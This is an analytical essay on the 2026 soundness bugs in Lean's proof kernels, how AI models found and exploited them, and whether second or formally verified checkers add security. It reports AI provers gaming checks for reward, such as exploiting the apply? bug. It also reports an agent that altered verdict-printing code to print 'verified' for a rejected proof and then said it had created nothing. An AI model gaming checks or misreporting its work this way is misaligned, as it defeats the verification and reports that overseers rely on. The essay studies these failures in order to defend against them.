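Patrick Hulin found the first fault with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) record the fix on 22 July. A proof under construction can contain free variables, which stand for things the author has temporarily assumed. A finished proof must not contain any, or it would depend on an assumption missing from its statement. The kernel checked for free variables in definitions and theorems, but not in "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs, until the fix extended the check to them. To exploit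 the fault, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, where they already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was unaffected because it keeps the attacker's code out of that process.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

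Lean's developers later published an account of the bug, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. She might define a tree, for example, as a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because the type she is defining appears inside another type, the list. To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that represents "list of trees".

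Some types have a *phantom* parameter, which none of their parts mentions. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any argument the author had given for a phantom parameter and never checked it. She could put an expression there that has no valid type, like *right (left h)* in the earlier example, and use it to prove False. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check these arguments, so the exploit needed a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. The fix makes the kernel check the arguments itself.

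Nanoda already checked that position, but it had a different fault. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the month from a date. It names the kind of structure it applies to, and the older version of nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof placed a bad projection where Lean's kernel didn't check, so Lean's kernel missed it, and nanoda checked the projection but accepted it.

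On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the files to a short proof of False and reported the fault. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day, in version 4.32.2. According to Lean's notice for that release (2026), an attacker could exploit the fault even against comparator, and people who check possibly malicious proofs should update nanoda as well. Jeremy Chen had separately reported nanoda's own fault, and a fix for it was available about a week before Gopinathan's report.

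It is unclear how one proof came to exploit both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug, which would explain why both faults surfaced within days of each other. If the model used a published report, anyone relying on two checkers would have been protected by updating them promptly, but if it found both faults unaided, then an AI can exploit separate faults in two checkers before anyone knows about either.

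The proof doesn't seem to have fooled many people. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), a wager between two formal-methods specialists, says Kumar used it "cheekily" when launching his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker he helped write and verify. Anyone who reviewed the files, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat. The case is therefore good evidence that a false proof can pass two checkers, but it tells us little about what an AI does when nobody wants an exploit.

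DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". The developers contradict this, reporting that nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped, and their account is specific enough to be convincing. The description is a much better fit for lean4lean, which had the same fault as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code.

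Lean's official kernel may have shared a weakness with nanoda too. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, says that Lean's kernel also failed to verify the structure that a projection names. Even without this weakness, the official kernel would still have accepted Kumar's proof, because it never examined the projection.

### The repairs of August

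Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Its release notes (2026) sort the kernel fixes by whether a false proof could have passed comparator. Apart from the two July faults, three of the fixes were for definite soundness issues:

- Lean has different rules for propositions and for data, and the kernel failed to recognise some types that could turn out to be propositions. It now recognises them. A false proof could have passed comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.
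- An author could choose names that clashed with the ones the kernel generates for nested types. The kernel now rejects those names. This didn't affect comparator.
- There was a fault in the module system, which controls what one file can see of another. This didn't affect comparator either.

The release also added checks against problems that nobody had shown how to exploit. A contributor noticed that the Collatz fix didn't cover a related kind of nested definition. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* describes that case as not known to yield False, but the next release rejected such definitions.

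That release, a patch on 21 August, also fixed three faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models and reported. Lean's notes for the patch (2026) explain each fault.

The first fault was in how the kernel stores the results of comparisons. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are the same after computation. Its test never matches expressions that differ, but it sometimes misses a match, so it could match A with B and B with C but fail to match A with C. To save time, the kernel grouped together all the expressions it had found equal, so it would match A with C if it had already made the other two comparisons. That match was mathematically correct, but the result now depended on the order of the comparisons. A carefully built input used this inconsistency to create a definition whose type disagreed with its rule for computing, and from that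 derived a proof of False. The fix stores the result for each pair separately. An OpenAI agent later built two different exploits from this fault, and nanoda catches both.

The second involved Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are interchangeable. The rule is safe only if nobody can extract data from a proof. Otherwise, two interchangeable proofs could yield 1 and 2, which would make 1 equal to 2. The kernel therefore has to check whether a term is a proof. When it couldn't complete this check, it wrongly treated the term as data. The developers changed the kernel to reject such terms, then found a copy of the old test in another file and fixed that too.

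Nanoda also accepted the false proof from the second fault. This is the case DeMillo and Lipton needed for their argument, because one bad proof passed two separately written checkers and the release notes mention no second fault. The developers believe that lean4lean rejects the proof.

The third fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts how many places are using each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so it can hold about 4.3 billion values. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could push the count past its limit, corrupt the kernel's memory and prove False. The counter now freezes at its limit. Reading the kernel's own code could not have revealed this fault. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it was unaffected.

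Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September 2026, stress that all three faults require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source but not to someone who checks only her own. The developers also changed the kernel to check the recursors it generates, which are the rules for reasoning about an inductive type. Previously, it added them without rechecking them.

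### Easier ways to get a false proof accepted

An AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted can exploit a fault outside the kernel if that is easier than exploiting one inside it. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug in `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a lemma to finish a proof. The command sometimes left a hidden placeholder and reported success without the usual warning that part of the proof was missing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies at least three solutions claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on the bug. One was for miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, and two were for PutnamBench, a set from a university competition.

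In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that Lean had compiled. They generated proofs through independent attempts and through a tree search that put more effort into plans whose proofs had compiled. The numbers below are counts of the proofs they had to throw out for depending on the placeholder.

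| Attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More attempts produced more false acceptances, as expected, since each attempt is another chance for one. The tree search also produced more than the independent attempts did. That is a risk when acceptance guides the search, but Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method. The 19 rejections are a large share of the proofs audited. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which appears to cite the same audit, reports them as 19 out of 44 compiled proofs. It also mentions a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition.

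Of the recorded results, these come closest to what sceptics fear, because nobody had asked the model to look for a bug. It had been trained on Lean's verdicts, and using `apply?` in this way earned it reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The word "any" goes well beyond the evidence, since the `apply?` bug only required a model to use an ordinary command that sometimes misreported success, while the kernel faults of 2026 took much more elaborate constructions.

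The `apply?` bug is also easy to remedy, because the placeholder appears in a proof's list of axioms even when a text search for "sorry" finds nothing. Comparator checks the axioms, so it should reject the proofs that Vamshi and Yang threw out, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the bug as a problem that comparator doesn't fully address.

A fault that the security company Trail of Bits described in September, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, is similar in this respect. The company's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new way of reviewing code. Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. With `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code, the researchers could prove both results, and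 the contradiction let them prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

Trail of Bits says this was not a kernel fault. The list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled calculation, and comparator would reject the proof unless the user allowed that entry. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and made the compiled function match its definition five days after the report.

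Some faults lie in code that no list of axioms covers. The August patch requires a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean produce wrong results. The official Linux releases had used one of those older versions. In *Who watches the watchers*, Gopinathan examined lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that AI had written and proved correct, and found no errors in the proved code but two bugs elsewhere. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and the other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

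### Fragile kernels or better ones

DeMillo and Lipton call these months the "Summer of Soundness Bugs" and think they show the weakness of the whole approach, since AI systems can also break the software that checks them. The strongest evidence for their view is how long the Collatz fault went unnoticed. VulnCheck lists every version of Lean 4 before the fix as affected. If that is right, neither years of proofs written in good faith nor Stérin's search in March revealed the fault. VulnCheck rates the fault's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10.

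Paulson, whose own system, Isabelle, is a rival to Lean, was more restrained. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he says he isn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and someone might find a monstrous one tomorrow. The question in his title is a good one, because Isabelle and HOL Light construct inductive types outside the kernel, from simpler logic that the kernel checks. A mistake in that code normally makes a construction fail, whereas the same kind of mistake in Lean can produce a false theorem. Several of the faults of 2026 were in Lean's treatment of inductive types, so they are stronger evidence against large kernels than against the idea of a small one.

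One can also see the summer as a period of repair. The faults already existed, and AI systems helped people find them faster than honest use had. Kumar's exploit is now a public test case, and Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

I think both readings are right about the facts, and that the important question is who finds a fault first. Defenders have some advantages, since a kernel is short, one report is enough to get a fault fixed, and users can recheck old proofs afterwards. But an AI company may have a stronger model than anyone outside it, as OpenAI did when it found the three faults that Selsam reported. Testing a kernel with last year's models gives limited assurance about proofs from this year's models.

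The two specialists behind the wager, who identify themselves as Max and Thomas, both expect people to find more soundness bugs in Lean and AI systems to exploit some of them, but they disagree about whether experts would notice. Max has bet $256 that within a year someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, gets attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, and is flawed in a way that takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

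Max's reason is that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that Lean is an obvious place to apply it. He also says it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the bugs it found or some turned up when a model cheated in training. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 attribute the discovery of the three August faults to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search.

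Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, thinks an exploit is hard to hide from people who can inspect it in many ways. For example, writing out Kumar's bad definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. An expert can also examine comparator's export without running any of the author's code. These are good reasons to expect experts to catch a suspicious proof once they examine the relevant part. But Thomas worries about an exploit buried in a very large proof, and the proofs that people most want to trust to a kernel are very large.

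Eight days before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Buzzard proposed four questions for any result "verified in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The last was whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. Every kernel that people tried accepted the Riemann proof, which used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check it with 80 parallel threads. Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance that something odd was going on at "approximately zero".

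That seems reasonable, because the kernels had just been through a summer of attacks and repairs, and a false proof would have to get past every one of them. But running a kernel can't settle Buzzard's last question by itself, because the kernel would accept a successful exploit as well as a correct proof. The answer also depends on how likely it is that an exploitable fault remains.

### What the number of bugs says about the ones left

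A single exploit proves that a kernel has a fault, but, as Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out about programs in general, no finite list of passed tests proves that it has none. A failed search can still be evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a kernel has a fault, and that a certain search would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

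(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

The 60% is hard to estimate because nobody knew how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to find a fault in Lean's kernel. In hindsight, the chance must have been well below 100%. If a stronger model also found nothing, the estimated chance of a fault would fall further, but that estimate would hold only until an even stronger model became available.

A count of the bugs found is just as ambiguous. Eight fixes in two months could mean that the code had many faults or that people had started looking. The overlap between separate searches helps to estimate how many bugs remain. Suppose one search finds 8 bugs and another finds 6, of which 4 are on the first list. The second search found half of the first list, so perhaps it found about half of all the bugs. That would make about 12 in total, and the two searches have found 10 of them, leaving about 2. Ecologists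 estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many they catch again. The method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Similar AI models probably look in similar places, so they will tend to find the same bugs and the estimate will be too low.

The Collatz case contains one possible repeat of this kind. Chen found nanoda's projection fault, and so did Kumar's model. If the model found it independently, that is slight evidence that nanoda had few faults left that were equally easy to find, but the repeat is not evidence of this if the model had read Chen's report. Either way, nanoda had at least one more fault, because it accepted the false proof that OpenAI's model produced in August.

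A better guide to how many bugs remain would be how much searching each new one takes. If the first took an afternoon and the tenth took a month with a much stronger model, there would seem to be few left. Lean's release notes list the bugs but not the computing time spent finding them. The kernel also changes between releases, so even a long search that finds nothing is evidence only about the version searched and the code that later versions keep.

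## Whether a second checker or a proved checker adds security

A user who worries that a kernel has a fault can require a second kernel to accept the proof too, or use a kernel with a correctness proof. Either may greatly reduce her doubts, but neither ends the regress. A second kernel helps only to the extent that its faults differ from the first's, and something has to check the correctness proof too.

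### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each accept a wrong output with probability a, and the user relies only on outputs that both accept. If their errors are independent, both accept a wrong output with probability a². If a is 1%, that probability is 0.01%, so the second checker rejects 99% of the wrong outputs that the first accepts.

Now suppose their errors have correlation r, where r is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the checkers accept exactly the same wrong outputs. Then

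P(both accept a wrong output) = a² + r·a(1 − a)

The second term is the extra risk from shared mistakes. It is at most a(1 − a), because the two checkers can't both accept a wrong output more often than one of them does. The fraction of this maximum that occurs is r. With a = 0.01 and r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%. That is about 31 times the risk if the checkers were independent, and the second checker catches only about 69% of what the first one misses.

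Making both checkers more accurate doesn't solve this problem if their errors remain correlated. Suppose each checker accepts a wrong output with probability a, and the correlation between their errors is r. When the first accepts a wrong output, the second also accepts it with probability a + r(1 − a), which is never less than r. If r stays at 0.3, the second checker will miss at least 30% of the errors the first misses, however small a becomes.

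Checkers developed independently can still have correlated errors, because some wrong outputs are harder to catch than others. Suppose every checker catches the same 99 of 100 wrong outputs and has an independent 50% chance of catching the other one. Each checker then accepts 0.5% of wrong outputs, and two checkers both accept 0.25%, which makes r about 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee published the general version of this argument in 1985.

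### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) reports John Knight and Nancy Leveson's test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

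The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same reasoning mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same awkward inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teachers can't explain all of the overlap.

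Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment didn't follow the method properly. They thought 200 tests were too few and that a more disciplined process would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, which engineers were using to calculate how reliable such systems would be. In a NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 programs, published in 1991, the programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

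Knight and Leveson were right that the programs did not fail independently, but their counts suggest that a second program is still worth having. On average, one program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a pair of programs both failed on about 13. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs in a million, so assuming independence is far too optimistic. Even so, where one program was wrong, a second one would have been right about 98% of the time (r in the formula was only about 0.02).

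These figures come from random inputs, but an AI trying to get a false proof accepted doesn't choose its inputs at random. It also doesn't need the two checkers to share a fault, because one proof can exploit a different fault in each, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did. The risk from this kind of attack depends on how likely each checker is to have any fault the AI can find. Suppose the chance is 20% for each of two kernels. If those chances are independent and the AI can always combine two faults in one proof, using both kernels reduces the risk from 20% to 4%. This is useful, but a much smaller reduction than squaring a small error rate would give. In practice, the AI may not always be able to combine the faults, because each kernel must also accept the part of the proof aimed at the other.

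### Lean's thirty-six kernels

Lean has far more kernels than most proof assistants. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site that opened in January 2026, listed 36 checkers by late November. Their languages include Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The site runs each checker on invalid proofs that it should reject, valid proofs that it should accept, and corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may also decline a test. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, so a checker that accepts one invalid proof ranks below one that accepts none but wrongly rejects several valid proofs.

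Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, although some declined to give a verdict on a few. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances in total. If those mistakes had been spread at random across the proofs, more than two or three checkers would hardly ever have accepted the same one, but six did. Those six include two pairs that seem, from their names, to be variants of the same program, which probably explains some but not all of the overlap. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, some inputs are harder to get right than others.

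A user therefore learns less from the number of kernels than from how they were written. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean, which derives from the official code, as "not really an independent implementation". Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental copy of nanoda with a shortcut added, but its *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch. Kiota also computes some of the information that a proof file supplies instead of trusting the file, so it relies less on the software that produced the file.

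Separately built kernels did help with one of the faults that OpenAI reported in August, which was in how the official kernel stored its comparisons. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that exploits this fault. Four versions of the official kernel accepted the exported proof because they generated the same faulty rule again when they rechecked it. Kernels that construct the rule in their own way rejected the proof. So did lean4lean, which shows that even a port can catch a fault in the original if it differs from the original in the faulty part.

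A second checker can also reject correct proofs. Lean4lean rejected 7 of the 150 valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte one called navier-stokes-euler. A user who required every checker to accept a proof would have to discard that one. She would do better to investigate the disagreement, because it shows that at least one checker is wrong but not which one.

Some claims about a checker are no substitute for testing it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* includes a description of a kernel written in Vow, a language designed for AI agents to program in, as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". That description stated an intention that nobody had proved the kernel met, and the kernel accepted two invalid proofs.

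All 36 checkers are supposed to implement the same logic. If that logic contained a contradiction, a proof of False could follow its rules, and every kernel that implements the logic correctly would accept it. A proof that the logic is consistent can protect against this, but adding more kernels can't.

### What a correctness proof covers

A correctness theorem for a checker has roughly this form:

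for every input x and statement S: if the checker accepts x as a proof of S, then S follows in the logic

A proof that a checker accepts only valid proofs covers every possible input, including the ones no tester has thought of. If the theorem is true of the program that actually runs, an AI will never get an invalid proof accepted, no matter how long it searches.

The theorem leaves several things for the user to trust:

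- *The logic.* The theorem guarantees that S follows from the rules. If the rules are inconsistent, everything follows from them.
- *The description of the logic.* To state the theorem, someone has to write the rules down formally. The theorem is about those rules, even if they contain a slip.
- *The compiler and the hardware.* Most such theorems are about source code, and Thompson's attack works on the step from source code to machine code.
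- *The checker of the correctness proof.* These proofs are far too long to check by hand, so somebody checked this one with a proof assistant, which has a kernel of its own.

### Gödel's limit

It would be convenient if Lean could prove that its own logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules this out. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Then T can't prove that T is consistent. The argument goes roughly as follows:

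1. We can code proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when T doesn't prove G.
2. Suppose T proved G. T could then verify that proof by calculation, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which means that G is false. T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
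3. The reasoning in step 2 is simple enough to carry out inside T. So T proves "if T is consistent, then G".
4. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. By step 2, a consistent T can't do that.

A kernel that implements a logic perfectly accepts a proof of False exactly when that logic is inconsistent. So if Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove from its axioms alone that a perfect Lean kernel will never accept a proof of False. Such a proof would give no assurance anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency.

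The missing assumption has to come from outside. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) states it in terms of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Work by Benjamin Werner and by Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. For Lean 3, Carneiro used the slightly weaker assumption that there are n of them for each whole number n. Someone who already accepts such cardinals needs no new reason to believe that Lean's logic is consistent.

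A correctness proof for a checker keeps most of its value despite Gödel's theorem. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving in Lean that the program accepts only what follows in the logic. Only the consistency of the logic needs the outside assumption. A user who trusts a proved checker therefore relies on that assumption instead of on the program being free of mistakes, and the assumption has the better record. People published several faults in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, all of them programming mistakes of the kind a correctness proof is meant to exclude, while nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of use.

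For many theorems, a user needs the axioms only to be consistent, which is a weaker condition than being true. As Kang and Kim explain, this holds for statements of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can run the test on any given number. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form. If such a statement were false, some number would fail the test, and the theory could prove this by calculation. If the theory had also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent, so a consistent theory never proves a false statement of this kind.

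### Proved checkers for proof assistants

Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could use Lean to prove things about it. He reports that he has proved parts of the kernel correct and that the work has exposed one soundness bug, which is now fixed. A user of lean4lean still has to trust the unproved parts, the compiler, and Lean's official kernel, which checked the proofs. Progress has been slow, and as late as January 2026, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a summary of a POPL talk, reported that nobody had formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

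By November, two checkers with a much stronger guarantee were in use on the Riemann proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a formal proof shows that neither con-leche nor con-ron will ever pass an invalid proof. This guarantee is "relative to set theory", the outside assumption that Gödel's theorem requires. It covers the logic as well as the code, which 36 ordinary kernels together could not do.

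In Lean Kernel Arena's tests, neither checker gave a wrong answer, though each declined three invalid proofs and six valid ones. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only what a checker accepts. Checking Mathlib took con-leche 17 minutes of computing time, about half of what the official kernel took.

The proof that con-leche is correct also had to be checked. One of the valid tests on the site is a large file called con-leche, which appears to contain the checker's own code and correctness proof. Con-leche accepts this file, but that adds little, because a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. The official kernel, nanoda and most of the other checkers also accept it, which is real evidence that the proof is correct. A user of con-leche therefore relies on these separate kernels even if she never runs them herself.

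Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a similar project called MetaCoq. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues presented a type checker for most of Rocq's logic and proved in Rocq that it was correct. Their proof assumed that every computation on well-typed terms eventually stops. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem prevented them from proving it in Rocq. The checker also left out some features of Rocq, such as modules. Its users rely on the software that translates it into an ordinary programming language and on that language's compiler.

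Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, is verified down to its machine code. Its developers proved in another proof assistant, HOL4, that any theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic, given an assumption about set theory. They built Candle on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. CakeML's developers ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4 to obtain a proof about the resulting machine code. This step uses no ordinary compiler, so Thompson's attack cannot enter there unless someone has corrupted HOL4 itself. Candle's users still have to trust HOL4's kernel, the formal model of the processor, the small amount of code that handles input and output, and the processor itself.

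### Certificates for solvers

The same approach works for solvers like Z3, which are too large for anyone to prove correct in practice. A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. Anyone can check the values it finds, but if it reports that none exist, there are no values to check, and a bug could have made it miss a solution. To address this, the solver can write a certificate that a small program can check.

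LRAT is a widely used format for such certificates. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four conditions on two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values satisfy all four. The certificate shows this in two steps, each of which names the earlier lines that justify it:

5. x (from lines 1 and 2). If x were false, line 1 would make y true, and line 2 would then fail.
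6. Contradiction (from lines 5, 3 and 4). Line 5 makes x true, line 3 then makes y true, and line 4 fails.

Each step lists the lines to use, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search for anything. This keeps it small enough to prove correct. Gödel's theorem is hardly an obstacle, because proving that these steps never refute a formula that has a solution takes only elementary reasoning, with no assumptions about huge infinite sets.

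One verified checker for SAT certificates, cake_lpr, uses CakeML, so its guarantee extends to its machine code. Philipp's own checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, but ran about eight times as fast on the certificates he tried with both. A user can choose how much speed to give up for a smaller trusted computing base. (Philipp took these timings on one busy laptop, so they are rough.)

### Checkers that AI agents wrote and proved

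Philipp wanted to know whether AI agents could build verified checkers without anyone having to trust the agents. He stated what he wanted, and the agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle theories and Rust code, including the proofs. Humans reviewed the specifications, about 5,100 lines or roughly the size of Lean's kernel, but not the code or the proofs. The system was supposed to stop the agents from changing a specification once it had passed review.

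For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They proved the first correct in Isabelle. The second was a faster Rust program, which they verified with Verus. But Verus relies on Z3, and the checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust solvers like it. So Philipp had a modified Z3 write a certificate for every answer that Verus used, and ran the checkers on those certificates. They certified all 3,726 answers. Using only the Rust checkers would be circular, because their own verification depends on those answers. The Isabelle checkers avoid this problem because they don't depend on Verus or Z3.

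The 3,726 answers came from the three checkers themselves and 17 small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight written by an agent. The result therefore shows that the method can cover the code it was designed for. Philipp doesn't claim that it would work as well on other people's programs.

Philipp's list of what a user must still trust is long, even after all this work:

- Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and several compilers
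- the part of Verus that translates Rust programs into logic, and Verus's standard library
- the programs that read the input files, some of which nobody has verified
- the code that prints the verdict
- the specifications, and the match between the Isabelle versions and the Rust ones
- the tools that stop agents from tampering with the specifications

Philipp also sets aside attacks on the operating system and the hardware. Some of the listed doubts concern real flaws. He knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus he used, although the guarantee doesn't depend on Verus alone.

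Comparing existing tools with the verified checkers and other references revealed faults in three proof checkers and five solvers. The checker lrat-check accepted a claim of contradiction with no supporting lines. Another, drat-trim, read 010 as 8 because it treated the leading zero as marking a number in base eight, as some programming languages do, and so accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula had no solution. The solvers Z3 and clasp reported that some solvable problems had no solution. People had used several of these tools for years to catch other programs' mistakes. Philipp reported most of the faults on 18 November 2026, and within three days clasp's maintainers had fixed theirs and Z3's maintainers had fixed two of three.

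Sundance, one of the five solvers, ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, then produced a valid certificate for the problem it had misread. Philipp's verified checker accepted that certificate when he ran it on its own. A certificate proves the answer to the original problem only if the checker reads that problem from the original file instead of taking the solver's version.

The agents' own work had similar weak points. Reviews of one specification found serious mistakes four times, each time after the agents' tests had all passed. In the fourth review, an agent built a false proof that the system both validated and certified, because two of the system's programs read the same symbol differently. Philipp then planted defects to see what would catch them. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but he found six gaps in the surrounding tools. For example, a change to the code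 that prints the verdict made a checker print "verified" for a proof it had just rejected. An AI agent had written that change during an earlier attempt at the experiment, then reported that it had created nothing.

Philipp fixed the gaps and reran the same attacks, but he notes that the new protections may not stop different ones. The protections also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent might find a way to alter them. Citing Knight and Leveson, he adds that a reviewing agent may overlook the same things as the agent whose work it reviews, because nearly all the agents used the same model. This matters less for proofs, because different kernels and solvers check the two versions, but specifications and unverified code have no similar safeguard. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one of each pair.

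### Which links disappear and which are new

If a user accepts only what two checkers both accept, the second can't make her believe a false theorem that she would otherwise have rejected. Its faults can only make her reject correct proofs, so adding it is safe even if it is much worse than the first. This is no longer true if having it makes her less careful about the first, or if she keeps adding checkers until one accepts. The main limit is that the checkers read the same exported file and implement the same logic, so a mistake in the file or the logic can get past all of them.

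A proved checker adds one more thing to trust, because its user now depends on whatever checked its correctness proof. This dependence is harder to exploit than dependence on an ordinary kernel. Someone attacking an ordinary kernel can write any proof he likes and needs only one that it wrongly accepts, but he can't change the correctness proof of con-leche, which already exists. A fault in the kernels that checked that proof matters only if the proof is wrong in a way that the fault conceals. Whoever wrote the proof presumably wanted it to be correct, so the long record of kernels with honest users is good evidence that it was checked correctly.

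This advantage is smaller if an AI also wrote the checker and its proof, since the AI may have been looking for a way to get them accepted. It would then make sense to check the proof with as many separately written kernels as possible. This takes little effort, because each kernel has to check the proof only once for each version of the checker, and every later user benefits.

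## Whether the checked statement is the one the reader meant

A perfect kernel on a perfect computer can still mislead someone who relies on its verdict, because it may have checked something other than what she has in mind. The formal statement may differ from the informal claim she cares about. The formal proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper, which leaves the paper's own argument unchecked. A theorem about a program or a machine is about a mathematical model of it, which may leave out something important. DeMillo and Lipton illustrated the danger of a wrong formal statement with an imagined proof of Euler's formula, but there are many real cases.

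### How one symbol can change a theorem

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Here is one way to write it:

for every N, there are primes p and q with N < p < q and q − p ≤ 2

Mathematicians have tried to prove this since the nineteenth century. Now suppose someone types ≤ in place of the second <:

for every N, there are primes p and q with N < p ≤ q and q − p ≤ 2

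This version allows p and q to be the same prime, which differs from itself by 0. That leaves only the claim that there is a prime above every N, which Euclid proved about 2,300 years ago. An AI would find the proof at once, and every kernel would be right to accept it. A reader who knows what the line is supposed to mean could easily miss the change.

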